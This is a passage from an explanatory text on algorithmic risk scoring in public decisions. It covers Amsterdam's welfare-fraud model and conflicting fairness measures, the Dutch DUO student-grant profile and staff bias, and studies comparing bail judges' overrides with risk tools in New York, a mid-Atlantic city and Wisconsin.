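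The correction seemed to work. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers.

### What happened in the pilot

For a few months in spring and summer 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. It also increased the number of investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. It was no better than a caseworker at identifying which applications deserved investigation.

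The comparison with caseworkers is hard to interpret because accounts of the pilot differ. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare its results with theirs.

The model probably flagged too many people because cases that deserved investigation were far more common in its training data than among new applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not have explained why the bias had reversed.

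Chance may be part of the explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 18 percent of the women. With 800 people in each group, that gap of about 3 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 3.6 points. The shares are assumptions, but they suggest that a pilot of this size could neither establish nor rule out a bias against women.

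Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted another 12 months to test and refine it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that it would have been very difficult to justify a model with such a bias. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

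Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who had shown bias against women and Dutch nationals in the city's test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision, and that it left the caseworkers' bias in place.

### Four measures of the same model

A longer pilot would have given the city better estimates of the model's errors, but the city would still have had to decide which errors to equalise. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model, before reweighting.

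| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged applicants, out of those who did not deserve investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

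The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but unfair to Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken. The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Reweighting narrowed the gap in that share between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, but widened the gap in the false discovery rate. It also widened a gap between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city had not looked for.

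The measures conflict because they are linked arithmetically. For any group, let p be the base rate, here the share of applications that deserve investigation. The true positive rate (TPR), called recall in the section on card payments, is the share of those applications that the model flags. The positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged applications that deserve investigation. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of applications not deserving investigation that the model flags.

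In a group of N applicants, the model correctly flags p × TPR × N. For every correct flag, it makes (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N applicants whose papers are in order gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

Suppose a model has a PPV and a TPR of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 30 percent, so 300 applications deserve investigation and the model finds 180 of them. Those 180 are 60 percent of its flags, so it flags 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. That is 17 percent of the 700 people whose applications are in order. In the second group the base rate is 10 percent, so the model flags 100 people, 40 of them wrongly, which is about 4 percent of the 900 whose applications are in order. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person who has done nothing wrong is almost four times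 as likely to face investigation in the first.

For the model to lower the first group's false positive rate to the second's and still find 180 errors, 85 percent of its flags in the first group would have to be correct. If the city can't build a model that good, it can set a stricter threshold for the first group and miss more errors there, or set a looser one for the second group and needlessly investigate more people there. When PPV and TPR are equal across the groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are the same or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

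The formula rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to about 3 percent and 1 percent. Reweighting can't be relied on for this kind of improvement because it adds no new information about applicants.

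The base rates are uncertain. The figures in the table imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases and 47 percent of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. A random control sample like DWP's would have given the city a better estimate, but it would still have reflected bias among the staff.

### The case for each measure

Somebody has to choose which measure to equalise, much as tax officials have to choose what an audit should find.

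Equalising the share flagged makes sense if investigations are a burden even when they are justified, or if nobody trusts the data showing which groups make more mistakes. But it doesn't take into account what investigators find. If the city flagged 200 people in each group of the example, it would miss at least 100 errors in the first and wrongly flag at least 100 people in the second.

An equal false discovery rate means that a flag is equally strong evidence whichever group the flagged person belongs to. When the rates differ, investigators disturb some groups on weaker evidence than others, as seems to happen to couples under DWP's model. Amsterdam rejected this measure because the city thought it focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the predictions and too little on the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

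The false positive rate measures how often applicants who have done nothing wrong are flagged for investigation. These applicants can't help how many mistakes other members of their group make. Equalising the rate between groups may require different thresholds, so that one person faces an investigation and another with the same probability of error does not.

Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, but this measure includes people who deserve investigation among those sharing the burden. If the city wrongly flagged 40 people in each group of the example, the shares would be equal, but someone whose application was in order would have a 5.7 percent risk of being wrongly flagged in the first group and a 4.4 percent risk in the second. If the purpose is to protect people who have done nothing wrong, the false positive rate is the better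 choice.

Some critics objected to the project whichever measure of fairness the city used. The Participation Council, a 15-member body that represents welfare recipients, called for an end to it in 2022, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build a model to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elected councillors had little chance to debate any of this. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" about the pilot rather than asked to vote on it.

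### A simple profile for student grants

The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used a much simpler formula and got into far more trouble. Students who live away from their parents receive a grant worth roughly €2,000 a year more, and some claim it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a risk profile to help decide whose address to check. In that time officials visited almost 27,000 students and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

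The profile's three main factors were type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. DUO gave each student points for age and distance, sometimes added a small adjustment based on age and time away from home, and multiplied the total by a factor for education. An 18-year-old on a basic vocational course who lived within a kilometre of their parents got 100 points, multiplied by 1.2, for a score of 120. A 22-year-old at university who lived more than 50 kilometres away got 15 points, multiplied by 0.8, for a score of 12. DUO considered anyone who scored 60 or more high-risk.

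No machine learning was involved. Staff chose the factors in 2010, largely from experience and common sense, as Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) explains. The weights came from a study of 934 students, but DUO has no record of how it selected those students.

In 2023 journalists asked lawyers about 376 students they had defended against DUO, and 367 of the students had a migration background. DUO held no data on students' origins, so it couldn't tell whether its checks as a whole were biased. It commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation, and the national statistics office later supplied figures on the origins of groups of students.

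Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, examined the scores of 298,882 students from 2014 and 2019. Their software grouped students by the three factors, without data on origin, and searched for groups with unusually many high-risk scores. In one group from 2014, the profile rated 50 percent of students high-risk, and an estimated 41 percent had a non-European background. In another group, it rated 3 percent high-risk, and an estimated 10 percent had a non-European background. Distance from home and type of education were proxies for origin.

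The researchers chose to compare the share of each group rated high-risk, the first measure in Amsterdam's table. One reason was that European law on indirect discrimination focuses on how a neutral-looking rule affects different groups. The other was selective labels, since DUO had checked only 3,179 of the 248,649 students in the 2014 data and did not know whether the rest were entitled to their grants.

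### How staff added to the bias

DUO's staff worked through a list of students in each region, roughly from the highest score down, and chose which students to send inspectors to. They could see names and addresses, and could pass over a student, for example one in a student house, or pick someone with a lower score whose living arrangements looked odd.

The profile rated students with a non-European background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. After staff made their selections, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as other students to be listed for a home visit. Even among students rated low-risk, staff picked them 1.8 times as often, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*.

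The rise from 2 to 6.2 may exaggerate what the staff added. DUO checked just over 1 percent of students in 2014, and the very top of the list may have contained a larger share of students with a non-European background than the high-risk group as a whole. The figure of 1.8 is better evidence of the staff's effect, because it covers students whom staff picked despite their low scores.

Algorithm Audit traces part of the problem to DUO's written instructions, which told staff to look for students registered close to their parents. The profile had already added points for this, so DUO was counting the same fact twice. The broken leg in Meehl's example, by contrast, was a fact the formula had left out.

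Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that, according to an investigation by the accountancy firm PwC, staff were already known in 2010 to select mainly vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch. The statistics office cautioned that its figures could not show whether individual employees were prejudiced, since instructions such as the one to leave out student houses could also cause bias.

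The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation. It is now reversing every financial penalty that resulted from the old method, in about 10,000 cases. It is doing this without reassessing each case, so the reversals don't mean that every student was innocent.

### Checking students at random

In June 2023 the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, told DUO to stop using the profile and check only a random sample of students. He admitted that this was "undoubtedly less effective", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*. DUO had already used random samples to measure misuse, and Algorithm Audit compared them with the ordinary checks.

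| How DUO chose the students | Year | Students checked | Misuse found |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2014 | 387 | 14 (3.6%) |
| At random | 2017 | 293 | 11 (3.8%) |
| By profile and staff | 2014 | 3,179 | 1,238 (38.9%) |
| By profile and staff | 2019 | 934 | 330 (35.3%) |

At face value, the old method was about ten times as effective as random selection. A thousand checks in 2014 found 389 cases of misuse. DUO would have to check nearly 11,000 randomly chosen students to find as many, and more than 10,000 of them would be following the rules.

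The profile explains only part of this difference. In the 2014 random sample, DUO found misuse by 7 of the 49 high-risk students and 7 of the other 338, so the scores helped. In the 2017 sample, which covered only vocational students, it found misuse by 2 of 111 high-risk students and 9 of the other 182. With so few cases, the second result could be chance, but it does not support using the profile on vocational students, whom the profile rated as the riskiest.

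DUO's success rate may also be inflated. DUO could withdraw a grant based on conversations with neighbours, while students needed hard evidence to clear themselves. Students who went to court won one case in four. Years earlier, DUO had noticed "a certain bias" in inspectors' reports. Inspectors may also have been prone to the confirmation bias that DWP tries to prevent by hiding its scores.

Random selection largely avoids the conflict between fairness measures. If DUO checks 1 percent of students at random, it can expect to check 1 percent of the rule-breakers and 1 percent of everyone else in every group. The share selected, the true positive rate and the false positive rate are then equal across groups, whatever their base rates. But precision, the share of checks that find misuse, falls to the base rate, so it will still differ between groups if their base rates do.

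Even when the agency chooses students for visits fairly, an inspector who misunderstands an unfamiliar household can wrongly accuse a student. Dijkgraaf told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that even students picked at random might win appeals.

DUO still checks students at random, according to the Dutch education ministry's progress report, *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). In a pilot, it tried a less intrusive first step by asking randomly chosen students to send written proof of their address, such as a rental contract, and many did. DUO plans to make this step permanent and reserve stronger measures for cases that the documents leave unclear.

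The ministry also wants a new risk model, but lacks enough reliable data to validate one. The random checks can supply that data, but slowly. The 2014 and 2017 samples together contained only 25 cases of misuse, far too few to test a profile with four types of education, five age bands and nine categories of distance. If about 4 percent of students misuse the grant, DUO will have to check about 2,500 students at random to find 100 cases.

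## Bail: are judges' overrides better than the algorithm?

A student-grant agency can check students at random, but no court will release a random sample of the defendants it thinks are dangerous. When a judge jails someone until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. But cases often go to whichever judge is on duty that day, and some judges release many more people than others. These differences can partly replace a holdout, because lenient judges release some defendants similar to those strict judges detain.

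In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, demand money as security, or refuse release. To decide, the judge has to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date if released and, in most states, also whether the defendant would commit a crime.

### Detaining more of a lenient judge's defendants

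*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduced contraction, a method that uses the differences between judges. Suppose two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, and 18 of them offend or miss court. An algorithm scores these 90 people and picks out the 10 riskiest, 6 of whom were among the 18. Jailing those 10 would have prevented 6 of the 18 cases, leaving 12 among the other 80 defendants, or 15 percent. The stricter judge also releases 80 defendants, and 14 of them, or 17.5 percent, offend or miss court.

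The stricter judge therefore prevented 4 cases of misconduct by detaining ten more people than the lenient judge. Detaining ten people chosen by the algorithm instead would have prevented 6, and detaining ten of the 90 at random would have prevented about 2.

The method works only in this direction. The algorithm chooses from people whom the lenient judge released, so their outcomes are on record. If it started from the 80 people the stricter judge released and chose ten more to release, nobody would know what those ten would have done.

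*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic, and the comparison rests on several assumptions. The two judges must hear similar cases. If the stricter one works nights and sees more violent defendants, 14 cases of misconduct might be a good result. The lenient judge must also not be unusually good at noticing dangers that the records leave out. If this judge detained ten people because of threats they made in the courtroom, and all ten would have offended, the judge would deserve much of the credit for the 15 percent, and a court that relied on the algorithm alone would not match it. Finally, misconduct must be what the judges were trying to prevent.

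### The New York study

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied contraction to bail decisions made in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They set aside about a quarter of the 758,027 defendants in their data for a later check. They trained a model on four fifths of the rest and tested it on the remaining fifth. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Judges had released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed a court date.

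New York law required judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, so the model predicted that risk. Kleinberg and colleagues call this outcome "crime" for convenience, so their best-known estimate, that the model could reduce crime by about a quarter, refers to missed court dates.

The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model rated as the riskiest 1 percent, and 56 percent of those released then failed to appear in court. This alone does not prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they may have known it was high and still thought jail too harsh.

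Comparing lenient and strict judges helps to separate these explanations. A strict judge who ranks defendants correctly should detain the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had followed the model's ranking, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants, but only a third did. Their extra detentions cut missed court dates by 9.9 percent. By following the ranking, they could have cut missed court dates by 20.1 percent with the same number of detentions, or by the same 9.9 percent while detaining an extra 2.8 percent of all defendants instead of 6.6 percent.

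The researchers checked the method's assumptions. They compared judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and found no systematic difference between the defendants of lenient and strict judges. They also trained a model only on people released by the most lenient judges and used it to predict how people released by stricter judges would behave. The stricter judges' defendants did about as well as predicted. They would have done worse than predicted if the lenient judges had been unusually good at detecting hidden risks.

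Contraction shows only what happens when a court detains more people. A court that followed the model throughout would also release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They assumed that detained defendants would have acted like released ones with similar records, much as lenders do in reject inference. On that assumption, the court could have jailed the same number of people and had 24.7 percent fewer missed court dates, or reduced the share of defendants in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent with no increase in missed court dates.

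Most of the first gain came from detaining high-risk people whose outcomes are known because judges had released them. As a pessimistic test, the researchers assumed that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. Even then, the algorithm would have reduced missed court dates by about 14 percent, or the number of people jailed by about 19 percent.

### Whether New York's judges had other goals

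A judge might release someone who will probably miss court but is unlikely to hurt anybody. The model could then look better than the judge only because it doesn't account for the judge's concern for public safety. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias, meaning that the outcome in the analysis leaves out something the decision-maker values.

They tested it by estimating what else would change if the court followed the model and released the same number of people. Arrests for new offences would fall by 11.1 percent, for violent crime by 15 percent, and for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3 percent. With a second model, trained to predict those three crimes, the share of all defendants, including those in jail, who were arrested for one of them after release could have fallen from 1.4 to 0.6 percent. So a judge who cared mainly about violence would still have done better by following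 a model.

Racial equality was another possible goal. Following the original model would have left the racial make-up of the jail population almost unchanged. Black, Hispanic and other minority defendants would have made up 90.1 percent of it, compared with 88.9 percent under the judges. The researchers report that a ranking designed with race in mind could reduce both missed court dates and the minority share of the jail population.

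These tests can't account for goals that nobody recorded, and the researchers chose bail partly because the law gives judges few goals to consider in those decisions. In sentencing, a judge may also consider punishment, deterrence and remorse, so an algorithm that predicts reoffending better than the judge does would not show that the sentence was wrong.

The judges' mistakes seem to have come largely from inconsistency. The researchers trained a second kind of model only on the judges' own decisions, to predict from the same recorded facts whether a typical judge would release a defendant. This model reproduced the judges' general habits but was unaffected by a defendant's clothes or a judge's bad mood. Releasing people in the order it predicted gave much better results than the judges achieved. The judges had more information than the model, but on balance the extra information, or their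 reactions to it, made their decisions worse.

Ashesh Rambachan later reached a more limited conclusion about New York's judges. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he estimates that at least 20 percent of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Because this is a minimum, the true share could be more than half.

New York's judges had advice from a six-item checklist, but not from the model. The gains were estimated as if judges would follow the model in every case. A court that lets judges override a model needs to know whether those overrides help.

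### Judges who can see the recommendation

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined whether judges' overrides were better than the algorithm in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges there made 37,855 bail decisions with advice from a risk-scoring tool. The detailed results are in the 2023 working paper, which has the same main findings.

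The tool adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest separately, each from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 for risk of a new arrest, about 16 percent of defendants, and release for everyone else.

Judges receive a report that also contains facts the tool ignores, such as whether the defendant is homeless or has a telephone, details of the alleged offence, and any warning from a court officer that the defendant may be a threat to someone. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which takes place by video and usually lasts less than five minutes. The researchers therefore had an unusually good view of the information that judges had but the tool did not use.

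Judges could override the tool for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the people it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

### Comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate

Some of these overrides reflect a different threshold for release rather than a different view of the defendant. A judge who thinks the court jails too many people will release some defendants with a score of 6, and more releases will usually mean more misconduct. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores.

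Let R be the share of defendants a judge releases, M the share of those people who then miss court or face a new arrest, and A(R) the misconduct rate if the tool chose the same number of people to release. The effect of the judge's overrides is

M − A(R).

A judge who follows the tool's ranking but uses a stricter threshold has an effect of zero. A positive effect means the judge ranked defendants worse than the tool did, and a negative effect means better.

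M comes straight from court records, but the researchers had to estimate A(R) by comparing judges, because judges detained some of the people the tool would have released. For all the defendants the tool recommended releasing, for example, they plotted the share each judge released and the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100 percent. Suppose judges who released 80 percent of this group had a misconduct rate of 14.2 percent, and judges who released 90 percent had a rate of 14.0 percent. Extending the line to 100 percent gives 13.8 percent, the researchers' actual estimate for the group. They repeated this for other score limits to cover the full range of release rates.

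Such a line would slope upward if judges detained the most dangerous people first, because judges who released more people would have to include riskier ones, and misconduct among those released would rise. Across all cases in this city, judges who released more people had about the same misconduct rates as stricter judges, or slightly lower ones.

### What the overrides did to misconduct

Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 16 of every 100 people the judges released missed court or faced a new arrest. The judges could have released the same number of people and reduced this figure to between 13 and 14 by following the tool's ranking. Angelova and colleagues put the difference at about 300 offences or missed court dates a year.

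They estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that nearly 70 percent did worse than releasing defendants at random. With random release, the misconduct rate would match the average for all defendants, which they estimate at 14.7 percent. The actual rate among the people judges released was 15.9 percent.

It follows that the court could lower its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, although the number of cases would rise slightly. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those 83 missed court or faced a new arrest. If the court released all 100, about 15 would. Seventeen more people would be at home, with one or two more cases of misconduct. Many people might accept that exchange, but the tool's accuracy can't determine whether a court should.

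Every judge in the study could see the tool's advice, so the results do not show how the judges would have done without it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation can itself change decisions, apparently because it changes how risky it is for a judge to be lenient. Measuring the effect of the advice requires a comparison like the randomised trial in Wisconsin.

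### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the 62 judges into two groups to learn what distinguished the better ones. Results for individual judges were too uncertain to identify the best 10 percent, so the researchers put a judge in the weaker group if there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the tool, and put the rest in the better group. Some judges in the better group were probably still worse than the tool, but the group as a whole beat it.

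| | Better group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 79% |
| Change in misconduct compared with the tool | −1.5 points | +3.5 points |
| Change in chance of release if the defendant had an out-of-state address | −3.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Change in chance of release if the defendant had no telephone | −6.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Change in chance of release if an officer noted an aggravating factor | −0.5 points | +2.3 points |
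| Change in release rate after a shocking case | +0.2 points | −5.6 points |

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for people with similar records. When the researchers predicted each group's decisions using only facts the tool also used, the predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges did better than their predicted decisions, so information the tool didn't have seems to have helped them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, like the judges in New York.

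Judging by the risk reports, the weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They also gave too little weight to aggravating factors that did predict it, such as a threat to a victim. But their predictable reactions to everything in the tool and the report account for only about 1 of the 3.5 points by which they raised misconduct. The rest came from inconsistency or from reactions to something the researchers could not see.

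Some of the inconsistency came from judges reacting to an earlier case. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a killing, a rape or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Such a case is almost no guide to the next defendant, and a different judge had usually made the original decision to release. Yet the weaker judges released fewer people over their next four shifts, while the better judges hardly changed. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but the drop across all judges, 5.4 points, is clearer. It was concentrated among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift, and the stricter decisions did not noticeably lower misconduct among the people released.

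The weaker judges also demanded money bail about 10 percentage points more often from people with the same score. To set a suitable amount, a judge has to guess what the defendant can afford, because the report contains nothing about the defendant's finances. Release may then depend on a person's savings rather than on how dangerous they are. The better judges more often released people on condition that they accept supervision, stay away from a victim or get treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

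The researchers surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to require money bail. Judges from the better group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race. Both groups said they used criminal records and current charges in much the same way.

Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering the alternatives. Sex, race, party, a law degree, experience as a judge and experience as a prosecutor made no clear difference. The study tested eight characteristics on only 62 judges, so one apparent link could easily be chance, and a court should not choose its judges on this basis.

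### Whether a court could let only the better judges override

Skill persisted to some extent. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If a judge was predicted from the earlier half to be one point worse than another, that judge was about 0.7 points worse in the later half. So a court could learn something from its judges' records, but it would need hundreds of cases per judge and would still misclassify some judges.

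The benefit would also be modest. The better group handled about a fifth of the cases and lowered misconduct in those cases by 1.5 points, or 0.3 points across the whole court. Ending the weaker group's overrides would reduce misconduct by almost ten times as much. Even the 0.3 points may be an overestimate, because the researchers used the same cases to identify the better judges and to measure their performance.

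A court could instead give the tool some of the information that the better judges used, as the researchers suggest. If a threat to a victim predicts misconduct, the tool can add points for it in every case. This would leave judges to handle facts too rare to include in a formula, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. The researchers also suggest telling judges more about people they released who later offended. That feedback would have to cover people who did well too, or it might only show judges more shocking cases.

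### How much depends on the extrapolation

Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the data put almost no limit on the share of judges who did worse than the tool. That share is zero if all of the detained defendants would have missed court or faced a new arrest, and 98 percent if none would have. The estimate of 90 percent comes from extending the trend across judges, so it is reliable only if that trend holds.

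The researchers did not have to extend the trend far for low-risk defendants, because at least one judge released nearly all of them. In one check, they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the best and worst possible assumptions about the remaining defendants. Between 87 and 90 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

The comparison with a lottery is much less secure. It depends on the average risk of all defendants, including the most dangerous, whom even lenient judges often detained. The estimate of 69 percent has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, and it varies greatly with the method used and the outcome measured.

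| Method or outcome | Judges worse than the tool | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| Curved instead of straight trend | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for when judges worked | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Arrests for violent crime only | 94% | 92% |

Recent theoretical work suggests that missing outcomes are sometimes less of an obstacle than they seem. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask when an analyst can prove that a better rule exists without assuming anything about how judges chose whom to release. They show that the analyst needs to check only the case most favourable to the current rule, in which every unseen outcome would have proved that rule right.

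Suppose a rule recommends detaining 20 people with similar records. Judges release 14 of them, and 2 of those offend. The most favourable assumption for the rule is that the 6 they detained would all have offended if released. Even then, only 8 of the 20 are offenders, so detaining everyone makes 12 mistakes and releasing everyone makes 8. Releasing all 20 is therefore more accurate, whatever the 6 would have done.

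The answer is less clear for the 5,863 people whom the tool recommended detaining in the mid-Atlantic city. Judges released 3,142 of them, and about 910 of those released missed court or were arrested again. If all of the other 2,721 would have done the same, the rate for the whole group would be about 62 percent, and detaining everyone would make fewer mistakes than releasing everyone. If the others would have behaved like those released, the rate would be 29 percent, and releasing everyone would make fewer mistakes. An analyst needs to use something more, such as the chance assignment of judges, to choose between these conclusions.

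Liu and colleagues require the new rule to make fewer mistakes in each of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, without widening the gap between the shares of each group it selects. Their proof treats a needless detention and a missed offence as equally bad, which few people would accept in a bail case. They also show that an analyst can estimate the best available combinations of accuracy and fairness by assuming that released and detained people with the same records would behave alike. That assumption is false if judges use private information well. No one has yet applied the method to court data, and it compares two rules rather than a rule and a judge.

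### Arrests and the judges' other goals

Most of the misconduct in the mid-Atlantic city was new arrests, and arrests measure crime imperfectly. Suppose 20 of every 100 people released in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police catch 10 of them in one neighbourhood and 5 in the other. A tool trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. A judge who treats both neighbourhoods alike will release more people who are later arrested than the tool would, and will therefore appear less accurate, even though the number of crimes is the same.

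Missed court dates don't depend on where police patrol, so they provide a useful check. On that measure, 76 percent of judges still did worse than the tool, although only 20 percent did worse than a lottery. The case against the average override is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that most judges do worse than a lottery depends on the arrest data. Patrols can't fully explain the arrest results, however, because the judges also did badly on arrests for violent crime, which police are less likely to overlook than drug possession.

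Judges might also have had goals besides preventing misconduct, although the law in this city forbids that. Angelova and colleagues looked for signs of such goals. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the tool. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74 percent of judges did worse within every group. About two thirds of all judges had a larger gap than the tool between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. The more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial equality.

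A judge who released parents to keep their children out of care could still look unskilled in this analysis, because the researchers did not compare parents with other defendants. Under the city's law those releases would be mistakes, and someone who thinks they were justified disagrees with the law rather than with the tool's predictions.

### When the decision changes the outcome

The treatment and supervision that the better judges required as conditions of release may have prevented some misconduct. If so, part of these judges' apparent skill in choosing whom to release may be skill in helping people after release, which the tool was never meant to do.

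The same difficulty is more serious in *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023), a study of parole officers in Georgia, who supervise people after prison. An algorithm gives each person a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. Among 8,352 people with scores close to a boundary between levels, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and more lenient supervision for 941.

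Within three years, police had re-arrested 55 percent of the people whose officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended, 62 percent of those whose officers followed it, and 63 percent of those whose officers were more lenient. The groups also differed in other ways; for example, people under stricter supervision were older and had fewer drug arrests. Assamidanov and Powell therefore relied on the chance assignment of officers near the boundaries. They concluded that stricter overrides reduced re-arrests and that lenient ones had no significant effect.

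Parole officers may only appear to override an algorithm better than bail judges do, because closer supervision might have reduced re-arrests just as much for people chosen at random. To credit the officers' judgement, researchers would have to show that the people officers chose benefited more than others with the same score would have. The lenient overrides are more promising for the agency, because they saved staff time without a detectable rise in re-arrests. Officers may have recognised who needed less supervision, or the higher level of supervision may have done little for anyone near the boundary.

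## The Wisconsin trial: judges with and without a risk score

Unlike the mid-Atlantic study, an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, could measure the effect of showing judges a tool's advice. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county gave the court a risk score in a random half of its bail hearings and withheld it in the other half, which served as a model-off group.

The county includes the state capital, Madison, and has about 540,000 residents. At the first hearing after an arrest, a court commissioner acts as the judge. The commissioner chooses between a signature bond, which costs the defendant nothing, and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit with the court before going free. Cash bail doesn't always lead to jail, because some defendants pay it.

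The score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. It assigns points based on a person's age, current charge and criminal record (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*). The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violent crime. A formula that reflects the county's policies then turns these into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of the hearings, the commissioner received all this on a printed sheet and could override the recommendation.

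### Small changes in decisions, none in outcomes

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. They had the formula's recommendation for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it.

| Formula's recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Score withheld | Score shown |
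|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Commissioners agreed with the formula in 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 76 percent when they saw it. They set cash bail for about a quarter of defendants whether or not they saw it, so the score affected which defendants got cash bail more than how many. When they saw the recommendation, they overrode 48 percent of cash bail recommendations and 11 percent of signature bond recommendations. The mid-Atlantic judges overrode their tool at similar rates.

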